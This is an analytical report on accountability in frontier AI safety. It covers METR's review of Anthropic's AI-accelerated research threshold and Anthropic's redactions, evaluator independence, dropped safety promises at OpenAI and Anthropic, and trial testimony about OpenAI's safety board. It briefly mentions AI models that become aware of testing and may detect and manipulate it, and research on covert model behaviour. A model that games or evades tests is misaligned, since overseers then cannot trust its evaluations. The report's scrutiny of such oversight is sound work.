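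It isn't obvious that Anthropic gained much from this. Admitting that the threshold might have been reached would have been uncomfortable for a company with a published safety policy. But Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and the admission might have appealed to investors, who like fast research. Anthropic also gave METR the private report knowing that METR would review it, which would be an odd choice if it wanted to hide the contents. Careless simplification is at least as good an explanation as a wish to mislead, though the effect on a reader is the same.

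In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on November 5, 2026, METR again agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on July 15 were low. But METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its own early warning threshold by then.

### What METR saw and what it estimated

METR had much deeper access for that review than it had before. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that METR staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, and that their combined time was equivalent to about two and a half people working full-time. They held about fifteen interviews. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's description of the data, which included measurements from several stages of training,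 benchmark scores for internal models and Anthropic's own analyses of how much AI was speeding up its work.

Anthropic could decline individual requests, though Brinsa reports that the access exceeded METR's expectations. METR did not ask to test the unreleased models itself and was not given the chance, so it relied on Anthropic's scores for them.

Most of the METR team concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The team said it wouldn't be surprised if the figure were nearer 1.3 or 3. The estimate applies only to well-specified tasks, where success can be clearly defined. The short version that reached the public left out most of these qualifications. For example, Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) summarized the finding as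 Anthropic developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier.

The main published evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Brinsa and Bot Mutiny report METR's estimate that the score has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

The interval is wide, but it still understates the uncertainty because it covers possible errors in each model's score and not the choice of which models to include. When METR changed its assumptions about how the difficulty of the tasks was distributed, its estimates ranged from 1.1 (almost no acceleration) to 2.9, and most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate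 the later improvement, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

The acceleration of 1.9 is also hard to compare with the threshold, because METR measured it against the average pace from March 2024 to October 2025, whereas Anthropic's policy refers to the *fastest* sustained pace from before AI contributed much. Brinsa notes that Anthropic may have had a relatively slow stretch before late 2025. If its fastest sustained pace was, say, 20% above the average, the acceleration would be about 1.6 under the policy. The benchmark figures alone therefore can't show whether Anthropic crossed the threshold, and "plausibly crossed" seems a fair description of them.

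The scores of unreleased models make it much harder to believe that there was a single jump, when Mythos arrived, and no lasting change in the pace. Mowshowitz points out that someone who looked only at released models could argue this. Adding the recent internal models also raised the estimate to 1.9, from about 1.7 in an earlier Anthropic system card.

### How much of it was AI?

The threshold's second condition concerns the cause of the acceleration, and the evidence for that is even harder to check. METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train the models themselves. It judged that factors other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, but guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. It called this judgement substantially uncertain. Anthropic's staff did not agree on the cause, and one researcher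 said hiring was probably the biggest factor.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration. The argument concerns research compute, the computing power that researchers use for experiments, which is separate from training compute. If AI lets researchers try more ideas, the company has a strong incentive to buy more research compute to test them. In the model Tadepalli uses, software progress is proportional to labour to the power of 0.55 times research compute to the power of 0.45. To double progress through labour alone, AI would have to multiply the researchers' work by about 3.5. If research compute grows equally, doubling both is enough, and AI deserves credit for only part of the result.

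This objection is reasonable, but it is based on Anthropic's incentives, while METR saw data on what Anthropic did. METR may have a good answer, but outsiders can't tell because, as Cotra points out, Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for thinking that AI was the main cause.

Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the assessment or see the unredacted version, offers a rough consistency check that uses no confidential information. A model's capabilities depend on training compute and the quality of its training methods. If compute isn't growing any faster than before, methods must improve more than twice as fast for overall progress to double. She assumes 2 to 3 times as fast. Better methods come from researchers' labour and from experiments, and if these matter equally, labour has to rise by the square of that speedup, or a factor of 4 to 9. The easiest ideas also run out sooner at the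 faster pace, so she raises her estimate to a factor of roughly 10.

In informal emoji polls on Anthropic's internal chat, staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. The match with Cotra's figure is only mildly encouraging, because she calls that figure very uncertain and METR treated the polls as very loose evidence.

Cotra concluded on November 6 that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Earlier that week, Anthropic had written in its S-1, the document a company files before it sells shares to the American public, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended S-1 on November 10, Anthropic said it had now met the threshold, based on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress rather than on what it had observed from current models. The company had conceded the main point within three months of telling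 the public "not yet", though it still disagrees with Cotra about whether its existing models were enough.

### What Anthropic removed

METR says in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that it could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, but METR could disclose that this had happened and say whether its findings depended significantly on what was removed. METR also published a table of the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss. Some of the redactions were hard to describe without revealing the redacted information.

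Anthropic said that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". The fear of speeding up rivals is a stronger reason for secrecy here than for most safety claims, because a detailed account of how AI makes one company's research faster is close to a set of instructions for another. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He also said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, according to Brinsa.

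METR reported Anthropic's reason without endorsing it, and said that readers had to rely on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal". A year earlier, METR had reviewed Anthropic's redactions and publicly called them justified. Since then, its access had become far deeper, but readers could see a smaller share of the important evidence. These changes are probably connected, because an evaluator can repeat most of a company's arguments publicly but much less of its training data and forecasts, which would be useful to competitors.

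There is little sign that Anthropic used the redactions to hide bad news. METR published the unwelcome finding that Anthropic had plausibly crossed its threshold. Mowshowitz reads METR as implying that the unpublished evidence makes a stronger case for acceleration than the published evidence. If he is right, anyone who ignores METR's judgement and relies only on the published numbers will underestimate how fast Anthropic is moving.

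But the redactions still keep useful evidence from readers. METR says that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own staff and Anthropic's researchers were unsure what to make of it. Other people should look at evidence like that. Anthropic also redacted METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks, which bears on whether the acceleration will continue, and it alone decided what was too sensitive. Amodei's own proposal would stop a company from removing findings merely because they were unfavourable, but the November agreement covered *any* non-public information, so readers have to trust that Anthropic showed restraint.

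### Can the public rely on METR?

Readers who can't see the evidence must rely largely on METR's willingness to tell them things Anthropic doesn't want them to hear. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges doubts that it is, citing the social ties between the two organisations, METR's small staff and Anthropic's ability to revoke its access.

The objection about staff has become weaker. METR went from one checklist interview in 2025 to about fifteen interviews in 2026, and in August it announced that it had raised around $71 million in commitments in six months. But two and a half people for eleven weeks is still very little staff time for judging the whole research programme of a company like Anthropic.

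Money is a smaller worry than it would be with a paid auditor, because METR took no payment for the November assessment. Anthropic supplied free tokens, which are credit for using its models, and METR used most of them to analyse data. METR says that the companies it works with have also given it access and tokens for its research and engineering, so it still benefits from their help. Rules about payment don't address the concern about social ties, because people can be reluctant to embarrass their friends even when no money is involved.

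In October, Anthropic published its standards for evaluators in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). The company says evaluators need expertise in testing frontier models and must be independent, which means holding no equity in Anthropic and not depending on it financially or operationally. METR seems to meet the equity and financial conditions, but its operational independence is less clear. Its main work requires secrets that only a few companies have, and METR itself says that this work relies on good relationships with them. It is also a little odd for a company to write the test of independence for the people who will judge it, though publishing the test is better than keeping it private.

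Gyges's most serious objection seems to be that companies can revoke evaluators' access. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without submitting it to AISI, so it is willing to skip an outside check. But withdrawing has become harder now that Anthropic has publicly announced that a METR team has employee-like access and will publish its results. If the results stopped, people would notice and ask why. In the four-company pilot, by contrast, a company could have withdrawn without anyone outside knowing.

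METR's name also appears on documents with quite different rules:

| Published | Subject | What a company could do to METR's text |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Anthropic's pilot report on sabotage | Review it before publication under a non-disclosure agreement |
| May 2026 | AI agents inside four companies | Redact or anonymise its own non-public information, but not approve the report |
| October 2026 | The misalignment section of the August risk report | Veto publication or redact any part |
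| November 2026 | The speed of Anthropic's research | Redact any non-public information |

The October 2026 review was one of the latest but had the weakest formal protection. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, explain that they started under older terms and worked only from Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed their review but made no redactions, and they changed none of their conclusions. Anthropic also had the right to edit METR's summary on Mythos 5.1.

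A right that a company never uses can still matter, because the people writing the report know it exists. It helps to read the redaction statement near the top of a METR document before reading the conclusion.

METR's publications are the best evidence that it is independent. It wrote that Anthropic's February report didn't support its own conclusion, and that the company had plausibly crossed a threshold it said it hadn't reached. Mowshowitz adds that METR's team hadn't expected substantial acceleration, so it doesn't seem to have been seeking that result.

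Those disagreements, however, were about evidence and thresholds. In October 2025, May 2026 and November 2026, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe was low. It may have been low each time, but nobody has yet seen what METR does when it thinks the risk from a company's models is high and the company says otherwise. Suppose METR would endorse a "low" rating 95% of the time when the rating is right and 40% of the time when it is wrong. An outsider who was 80% confident in the rating should then become about 90% confident on hearing that METR agrees. The 40% is a guess, and METR's record so far gives little basis for a better one.

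METR's criticism of Anthropic deserves more weight than its agreement, because METR has reasons to stay on good terms with the company and no obvious reason to invent a fault. Readers should therefore mostly believe METR when it says that the evidence was inadequate or that a threshold had plausibly been crossed. Its more precise estimates, such as AI's 80% share of the acceleration, deserve less confidence, more because other experts might interpret the same evidence differently than because of doubts about METR's honesty.

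More evaluators would help with that, especially if two of them saw the same material and reported separately. Anthropic says it is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and is in early talks with others, including Hugging Face. But each new evaluator is another place from which secrets could leak. METR disclosed two security incidents in August. In one, attackers stole a key for using public models. METR believes the attackers got no sensitive information in either incident.

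In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) would rather companies publish the evidence, because the science is too immature for anyone to rely on opaque judgement. If they don't, some people want lawmakers to see it. Mowshowitz endorses the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic. On November 27, a UK parliamentary committee requested the unredacted report by letter.

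## Which safety claims and promises were dropped?

Outsiders don't need a company's private evidence to notice that it has abandoned a promise. They mostly need the old wording and some patience.

In an open reversal, a company announces that it is dropping a promise or no longer believes a claim. In a silent lapse, it stops keeping a promise or changes the wording without telling the people who relied on it. A claim is still pending if its deadline has not passed, even if the company seems unlikely to meet it. These labels don't indicate whether the company was right to change course, because keeping a harmful promise can be worse than openly dropping it.

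### How outsiders notice

The easiest way to find dropped promises is to compare versions of a document. Anthropic keeps past versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy online, some with a "redline" that marks the changes. In the first version, from September 2023, Anthropic promised to define its fourth AI Safety Level (ASL-4) by the time its models reached ASL-3. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards, and a journalist noticed that the current policy didn't fully define ASL-4. Anthropic replied that the 2023 version was outdated, and that it had already defined which abilities would call for ASL-4. But in 2023 it had also promised tests for warning signs. Anthropic discussed the change in a redline but didn't mention the dropped promise in the summary on the main page. This was close to a silent lapse, since readers had to look for the information.

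A company's own description of a change doesn't always show how significant it is. Anthropic called its May 2025 update a "minor revision", although the update excluded many more insiders from the company's security standard.

Deadlines are easier to check if outsiders can see whether the work is finished. In 2024 Anthropic admitted that it had completed a round of tests three days after its three-month limit. It then extended the limit to six months to avoid rushed testing. The delay was minor, but outsiders knew about it only because Anthropic disclosed it. Anthropic later promised to publish a risk report every three to six months, and outsiders can check that it has kept this promise, since one report came out in February 2026 and another by mid-August.

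When a company closes a team, the news usually gets out because staff talk to reporters. It is harder to know whether the work has stopped, because the same people may continue it elsewhere in the company.

### OpenAI's 20%

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team, Superalignment, to work out how to control AI much smarter than people. The company aimed to solve the core technical problems within four years and promised the effort 20% of the computing power it had "secured to date" (*Introducing Superalignment*, 2023). The team planned to build an automated alignment researcher about as capable as a human one, then use vast amounts of computing power to scale up its work. OpenAI would test its methods by deliberately training misaligned models and checking whether the methods detected them.

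OpenAI admitted that it might not succeed. It also said in a footnote that solving the problem included convincing the machine learning and safety community that it had done so, which is a good standard.

OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25 people in May 2024, just after its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left. About six people familiar with the team's work told Fortune that OpenAI had never given it anything close to the promised share of its computing power (Kahn 2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*). The team had to rely on the ordinary quarterly budget, and senior managers routinely refused its requests for extra capacity between budgets. OpenAI did not respond to a request for comment.

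Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #16* quotes an April 2026 New Yorker report that the team got only 1% to 2% of the company's computing power, according to four people who had worked on the team or closely with it. One researcher said that most of this was on the oldest machines with the worst chips. When Leike complained to Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, she told him to stop pressing the point because the commitment had never been realistic. The researchers believed that OpenAI was saving the better hardware for work that made money, which OpenAI disputes.

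The team probably did get far less than 20%. Fortune's sources were anonymous, and some may also have spoken to The New Yorker, so there may be fewer than ten separate witnesses. But some spoke despite fearing for their jobs, and others despite fearing that they would lose shares in the company under agreements that forbade criticism. One of them also disagreed with the rest about when the shortage began, which suggests that they weren't repeating an agreed story.

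It is harder to say whether OpenAI broke its promise, because the wording was ambiguous. One of Fortune's sources said the team never learned whether it would get 20% each year, 5% a year for four years, or 1% or 2% at first and most of the total in the fourth year. Suppose, using invented numbers, that OpenAI had 100 units of computing capacity in the first year and doubled it every year. The table shows how much capacity the team would get under each reading.

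| Reading of the pledge | Units in the first year | Total over four years | Share of OpenAI's total capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of all capacity, every year | 20 | 300 | 20% |
| 20% of July 2023 capacity, every year | 20 | 80 | 5.3% |
| 5% of July 2023 capacity, every year | 5 | 20 | 1.3% |
| 1% of July 2023 capacity for three years, then the rest | 1 | 20 | 1.3% |

Many people remember the promise according to the first reading, but the phrase "secured to date" rules that reading out. It would have provided fifteen times as much computing power as either of the last two. A team with 1% to 2% of the company's computing power was getting too little under every reading except the last. (Even if capacity had already doubled, 2% of it would be 4 units, less than the 5 required.) Under that last reading, OpenAI owed most of the computing power in the fourth year, but it disbanded the team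 in the first.

In July 2024 five senators wrote to OpenAI (US Senate letter, 2024) to ask whether it would honour the pledge and what steps it was taking. OpenAI said that it would, according to NDTV, and Sam Altman, its chief executive, described the pledge as covering safety efforts "across the entire company". OpenAI told the senators that it had always meant the computing power for this wider work, not for one team alone.

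The original announcement partly supports that reply, because OpenAI had written that it expected many teams to contribute. But OpenAI had promised the computing power for aligning superintelligence, and had described its safety work on current models such as ChatGPT as additional to that. If all safety work counts, OpenAI could use the whole 20% on filters for ChatGPT and none on aligning superintelligence. The reply also gave no figure for how much computing power OpenAI had used so far, so outsiders couldn't check even this broader version of the promise.

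OpenAI seems to have let this promise lapse without saying so, though it denies this. The four-year goal isn't due until July 2027, but the team responsible no longer exists. OpenAI also got much of the benefit of its promise immediately. Its announcement was partly a job advertisement, and Leike told The New Yorker that the pledge was "a pretty effective retention tool". Companies have an incentive to make promises large and vague if they can use them to recruit people now and decide years later what they meant.

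Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported in February 2026 that OpenAI had closed another team, moving its seven employees elsewhere and making its leader, Joshua Achiam, "chief futurist". The team largely explained OpenAI's mission to employees and the public, according to Data Phoenix, although it also worked to keep the company's operations consistent with that mission. Its closure is therefore weak evidence about technical safety research.

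According to a New Yorker article cited by Tech Brew, an OpenAI representative seemed confused when the magazine asked to speak to researchers working on existential safety, and replied, "That's not, like, a thing." The representative may just have been badly informed, as OpenAI had published its work with Apollo on covert behaviour the previous September.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic was the first company to publish a policy of this kind, and 11 others have since adopted similar ones, according to Williams and Freund's comparison of the old and new policies, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. In 2023 Anthropic said it would need stronger safeguards as its models became more dangerous. PC Gamer quotes Anthropic's statement that this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if its safeguards did not keep up with its models.

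The promise always had an exception. At first, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as when a reckless rival was close to causing a global catastrophe. From October 2024, it could also do so if a rival passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk, including the risk from its own models, and press the US government to act.

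Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on February 24, no longer implies a promise to pause. Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of what its rivals do from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says it "cannot commit to following" the recommendations on its own. It moved security against state-backed theft into the recommendations. It kept its existing safeguards and added regular risk reports and a public list of safety goals that are "not hard commitments".

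Anthropic could already have weakened its safeguards under the old exception, so the change was partly one of emphasis. But Williams and Freund explain that Anthropic used to start with strict future safeguards, which it could lower if rivals didn't match them. It now starts with weaker ones and will strengthen them if rivals strengthen theirs, or if it has a clear lead.

Anthropic made this reversal publicly, but disclosed some parts of it more clearly than others. Anthropic (2026) published a frank account of what had and hadn't worked, but did not mention the pause. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, gave the plainest description in a separate post of his own, where he called the move away from implied commitments to pause the rewrite's biggest change. Anthropic's page of past versions also lists no redline for this version, perhaps because too much of the text changed for one to be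 useful.

Anthropic gave three main reasons. The first was that tests hadn't produced the clear warnings it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but those tests couldn't show that the risk was high either. Longer studies took so long that more powerful models were available by the time they finished. The second reason was that governments had acted slowly, and the third was that the strongest safeguards might be impossible for a single company. Anthropic argued that if only the careful developers stopped, the least careful ones would set the pace. Futurism quotes Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, telling TIME that stopping "wouldn't actually help anyone".

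Williams and Freund describe another argument for the change, which is that a company has a reason not to declare that a model has crossed a threshold if doing so would force it to pause. That incentive may have remained after the promise was dropped, given Anthropic's public statement in August that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research.

Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thanks Anthropic for admitting the change in advance but says the company broke promises that people had relied on. His best evidence is what its staff used to say about the policy. When a critic complained that the policy didn't say when Anthropic would pause, Evan Hubinger, a researcher there, replied that the conditions were "very clear". Hubinger still defends this comment, saying he meant that the policy stated the conditions clearly, not that they would never change. Oliver Habryka,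 who runs the forum LessWrong, says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company.

Hardly anyone in this debate wants Anthropic to pause merely because it once said it would. Habryka thinks the old policy was unworkable and Anthropic was right to drop it, but that the company should answer for having published it. Williams and Freund, who already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, prefer that it openly drop the promise rather than keep one it wouldn't have honored. They also say Anthropic let people believe the promise was binding. Openly dropping it in 2026 does little for people who trusted the company in 2023 because of that belief.

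The change looks more important because less than nine months later, Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research. The old policy used much the same measure, a doubling of the pace of AI progress, for its highest level of research ability. People generally understood that level to require security against state-backed thieves. If the old policy had still applied in November, Anthropic would probably have had to provide that security, pause, or invoke its exception.

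Anthropic was open about acting before the requirement took effect. It had said in February that it was rewriting the policy "before we reach these higher levels". It may well have been right that a pause would do more harm than good. But people who had predicted that companies would drop their commitments when keeping them became difficult were also right. Outsiders should therefore trust the safeguards a company already has much more than its promises to make large sacrifices later.

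By July, Anthropic had revised the new policy four more times. Some changes strengthened outside oversight. In April it let its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its mission, request outside reviews of risk reports and approve the reviewers. It also clarified that it could still pause whenever it saw fit, which is much weaker than a promise to pause.

### Google DeepMind's negative results

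In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it was giving lower priority to a method it had invested heavily in, and published the experiments that had changed its mind.

The method uses sparse autoencoders. A language model's internal activity is a long list of numbers, and a single number rarely corresponds to one idea. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that learns to rebuild this activity from a large dictionary of features, using only a few at a time. These features are concept-like patterns, which circuit tracing also relies on. The team had released hundreds of sparse autoencoders for Google's open Gemma 2 models in 2024 so other researchers could study them.

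The team then tried the method on a practical task, detecting harmful intent in users' requests, including requests unlike the training examples. It compared detectors built from the features with a linear probe, a very simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of the model's raw internal numbers. The linear probe did better, especially on unfamiliar requests, and needed much less computation.

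Sparse autoencoders may still be useful. A linear probe needs labelled examples of what it is meant to find, while a sparse autoencoder's dictionary of features may reveal something nobody thought to look for. The researchers themselves found the features helpful for spotting faults in their data, and they described their decision as a change of priorities rather than a verdict on the whole method.

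Outsiders learned what the team had tried, which methods had worked better and what the team planned to do next, and they could run similar comparisons on open models. OpenAI gave them nothing comparable about its 20% pledge. But it was much easier for Google DeepMind to be candid, because it had not promised the public that the method would work and had no product that depended on it, and because researchers can earn respect by publishing a useful negative result.

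### Reading models reliably by 2027

The following month, Anthropic's Dario Amodei set a far more ambitious goal in an essay on the urgency of interpretability, writing that Anthropic aimed for interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027. He did not promise this, and elsewhere in the essay he made a more cautious bet that a sophisticated and reliable way of diagnosing problems in even very advanced AI would arrive within five to ten years.

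The goal is still pending. Anthropic has less than four weeks left if "by 2027" means before the year begins, and almost thirteen months if it means by the end of the year.

To know whether a tool detects most problems, someone has to estimate how many there are, including those nobody has found. One way is to have two teams search the same model separately. Suppose the first finds 20 problems, the second finds 15, and 10 appear on both lists. The first team found two-thirds of the second team's problems, which suggests that its 20 are about two-thirds of all the problems, or about 30 in total. The true number is probably higher, because problems that are easy for one team to find tend to be easy for the other. Planting problems and counting how many are found gives another estimate, but only if the planted problems are as subtle as real ones.

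Anthropic has made progress. By late 2026 it was using readouts from inside its models to measure how often test awareness affected their choices. This specific problem matters a great deal, and a model's written answers could hide it. Outsiders have also had some success with circuit tracing on open models.

The summer's break-ins are the strongest evidence that the goal is still some way off. Anthropic's testing before release gave no warning of them, so any interpretability work in that testing missed the problem too. In its February policy, Anthropic says it plans to combine interpretability with other ways of assessing a model's behaviour, and that it can't make guarantees about technology that may increasingly be able to "detect and manipulate testing".

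Nobody seems to have published an estimate of the share of a frontier model's problems that interpretability finds. Without one, Anthropic couldn't convincingly say in January that it had met the goal, and it probably won't have met it by then. Whether it will have done so by the end of 2027 is harder to predict, because AI is doing a growing share of the research. Anthropic could make its eventual answer more believable by saying now which problems it will count and who will count them.

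### Why these cases give no rate of broken promises

This section includes only lapses that someone noticed, and some are much easier to notice than others. Suppose one company makes 50 precise promises, publishes every change and breaks five, all of which outsiders spot. Another makes 50 vague promises and breaks 20, but outsiders spot only three. The second company would have the better reputation despite breaking four times as many promises. Anthropic appears often here partly because it publishes many dated documents.

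Kept promises also attract less attention than dropped ones. For example, one of Anthropic's new goals was to launch ambitious security research projects. By April 2026 it had launched them and replaced the goal with more detailed ones.

To estimate how often companies drop safety promises, someone would have to record every promise when it is made and check it on its due date. Anthropic says it will keep its old lists of goals online, which would help. But the checker would still have to decide how to score a promise like OpenAI's 20% compute pledge, which on one reading isn't due until July 2027.

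## What have departing staff and sworn witnesses contradicted?

Outsiders can compare a company's promises with what it later does, but they usually learn what happened inside only when someone who was there talks. Since 2024 many people have, some of them under oath.

Departing staff and sworn witnesses make three kinds of statement. They may dispute a specific fact, such as whether a company's lawyers exempted a model from a safety review. If they are right, someone at the company said something false. They may criticise the company's priorities, for example by saying that it puts products before safety. That criticism can be fair even if everything the company has published is true. Or they may disagree with the company about future risk, which nobody can settle yet.

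Departing staff and sworn witnesses have contradicted few specific factual claims about safety, and the best-documented case proves less than its headlines suggested. Most of their statements concern priorities or future risk, although news reports often call them all "warnings".

### Murati and the safety board

That case comes from a lawsuit in which Elon Musk accused OpenAI, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, of turning a charity into a business. Musk had co-founded OpenAI and given it $38 million. The trial was in Oakland, California, in April and May 2026. Several people who had seen how OpenAI handled safety had to testify, although the trial wasn't about safety claims.

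On May 6 the court watched a recorded deposition by Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer until 2024. She said Sam Altman had told her that the legal department had decided a new model did not need to go through the deployment safety board, an internal body that reviews models before release (Peters, 2026, *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*). When a lawyer asked whether, as she understood it, Altman was telling the truth, she said "No." She had checked with Jason Kwon, whose account did not match Altman's, and then made sure the board reviewed the model. *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Testifies About Sam Altman Allegedly Lying to Her* reports that Kwon ran the legal department at the time and that The New Yorker identified the model as GPT-4 Turbo.

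Murati is a good witness to what Altman and Kwon each told her, because she heard them both directly. Her evidence that Altman lied is weaker, because he may have misunderstood Kwon or talked to somebody else in the legal department. Kwon would be the obvious person to ask.

Altman made the statement to a colleague, not to the public, and the model did go through the review, so OpenAI could truthfully have told customers that its safety board had reviewed it. Her testimony is therefore little evidence about whether the model was safe. It is more relevant to claims that a company follows its own procedures, since the procedure worked in this case because an executive doubted what her boss had told her.

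Murati didn't present the episode as a safety scandal either. She called her criticism "completely management related" and said Altman had made a hard job harder. According to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026), she had also wanted him to remain chief executive in 2023 because she feared the company would fall apart without him.

Altman testified six days later. Musk's lawyer named Murati and three other witnesses who he said had accused Altman of lying to or misleading them. Altman replied that he didn't know what they had said but disagreed, as The Mendocino Voice (2026) reports. He called himself "an honest and trustworthy businessperson". When the lawyer asked whether he always told the truth, he said there had surely been times when he had not, according to Ruwitch (2026), in *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon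 Musk's accusations*. These general answers don't explain where he got the idea that the lawyers had exempted the model. OpenAI responded more broadly that Musk, who owns a competing AI company, was trying to damage a rival.

### GPT-4 in India

Rosie Campbell, who worked at OpenAI from 2021 until 2024, testified that Microsoft had put a version of GPT-4 into its Bing search engine in India before the deployment safety board had evaluated it, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*.

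If Campbell is right, the board did not always review OpenAI's models before the public used them. But she also testified that this model did not pose a huge risk. She was worried about the precedent, because a company that skips one review may skip another when more is at stake. It is also unclear how much OpenAI is to blame, since Microsoft deployed the model.

OpenAI's lawyers got Campbell to agree that, in her "speculative opinion", OpenAI's approach to safety was better than that of Musk's company, xAI. Her agreement suggests that she was trying to be fair, but it doesn't rebut her point about India.

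### What the board could see

OpenAI's founders had also presented the company's structure as a safeguard. *Sam Altman May Control Our Future* (Farrow and Marantz, 2026) explains that they set it up as a nonprofit whose board had to put humanity's safety before the company's success and could fire a chief executive who proved unreliable. The trial testimony contradicts the claim that this structure was a safeguard more directly than it contradicts anything OpenAI said about a model.

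Tasha McCauley, a director until November 2023, testified that the board had little confidence in the information it was getting. Altman had not told the directors that OpenAI was about to launch ChatGPT, and TechCrunch reports that he lied to one director about McCauley's intentions towards another, Helen Toner. Shivon Zilis, also a director, remembered "extreme concern" about the launch. *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reports that Sutskever confirmed that, as a director and OpenAI's chief scientist, he had written a memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". Farrow and Marantz, who read Sutskever's memos, say he also accused Altman of deceiving colleagues about safety protocols.

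The board fired Altman in November 2023. He was back in less than five days, and Toner, McCauley and Sutskever lost their seats. A board that can't make a dismissal last a week is a weak safeguard, whether or not the witnesses are right about Altman's honesty.

Altman insisted in court that he was fired because of miscommunication and a breakdown in trust. He doubted that a lack of candour was the board's full reason, since the directors asked him to come back the next morning, as Daily Journal's *Musk lawyer presses Altman on honesty in OpenAI trial testimony* (2026) reports. OpenAI gave a similar explanation in March 2024, when it summarised an outside law firm's inquiry and attributed the firing to a loss of trust, not a concern about product safety. TechCrunch, however, lists the deployment in India among the warning signs that led the board to act. Tech Brew notes that the inquiry did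 not produce a written report, so nobody outside can check OpenAI's summary.

The verdict in Musk's suit against OpenAI left these disputes unresolved. AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that the nine jurors took two hours to find that Musk had sued too late, and that the judge adopted their advisory verdict and dismissed his claims. The jurors did not rule on the merits (Fortune, 2026). Asharq Al-Awsat's *Musk Loses Blockbuster OpenAI Suit as Jury Says Too Late* (2026) says Musk gave that as his reason for planning an appeal. Even a ruling on the merits would have been about charity and money, and the court could have reached one without deciding what Altman told Murati.

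### Adler and the mental-health claim

An insider who can't contradict a company's claim may still know what evidence the company should have. In October 2025, Altman wrote that OpenAI had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" with ChatGPT and would therefore relax some restrictions and allow erotica for verified adults. Two weeks later, Steven Adler, who had led product safety work at OpenAI and left in 2024, challenged this in an essay for The New York Times. He didn't call the claim false, but he said the public deserved more than the company's word and asked OpenAI to prove it.

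OpenAI had released some figures on October 27, the day before the essay appeared. It estimated that in any week about 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had around 800 million weekly users, so those shares come to about 560,000 and 1.2 million people. OpenAI also said an update had cut undesirable responses in sensitive conversations by 65% to 80%. In difficult test conversations about suicide and self-harm, the model's replies met OpenAI's standard 91% of the time, up from 77%.

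Adler objected that OpenAI had given no figures from earlier months, so readers couldn't tell whether the problem among users was getting better or worse. The complaint is fair, but a fall in those figures wouldn't have proved much either, because they cover people in distress, and ChatGPT may have harmed some of them, helped others and made no difference to the rest. The improvement in responses is better evidence of mitigation, but OpenAI wrote the standard and ran the test.

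Adler had left OpenAI before the problems of 2025, so he had no inside knowledge of whether they had eased. But he was in a good position to know that OpenAI could measure them, and his challenge depended only on that.

### Complaints about priorities

Leike's resignation in May 2024 set the pattern for many later ones. He wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" at OpenAI, and that his Superalignment team had struggled to get computing power. Altman agreed that OpenAI had a lot more to do. Leike joined Anthropic the same month.

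Unlike his complaint about products, which was a judgement, his complaint about computing power was a factual claim that other people could confirm or deny. Members of his team later backed it up with figures. Criticism of priorities is much more useful when it includes a number, such as the share of staff who work on safety or how often test results have delayed a launch.

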